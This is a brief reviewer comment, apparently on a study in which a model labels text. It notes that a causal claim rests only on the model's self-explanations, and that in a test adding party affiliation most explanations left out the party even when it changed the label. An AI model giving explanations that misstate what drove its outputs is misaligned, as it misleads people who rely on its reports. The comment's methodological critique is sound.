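The first sentence makes a causal claim supported only by the model's own explanation. In the team's invented test of the party line, most explanations didn't mention the party even when adding it had changed the label. If the team wants to say what influenced the labels, it should report the results of that test.
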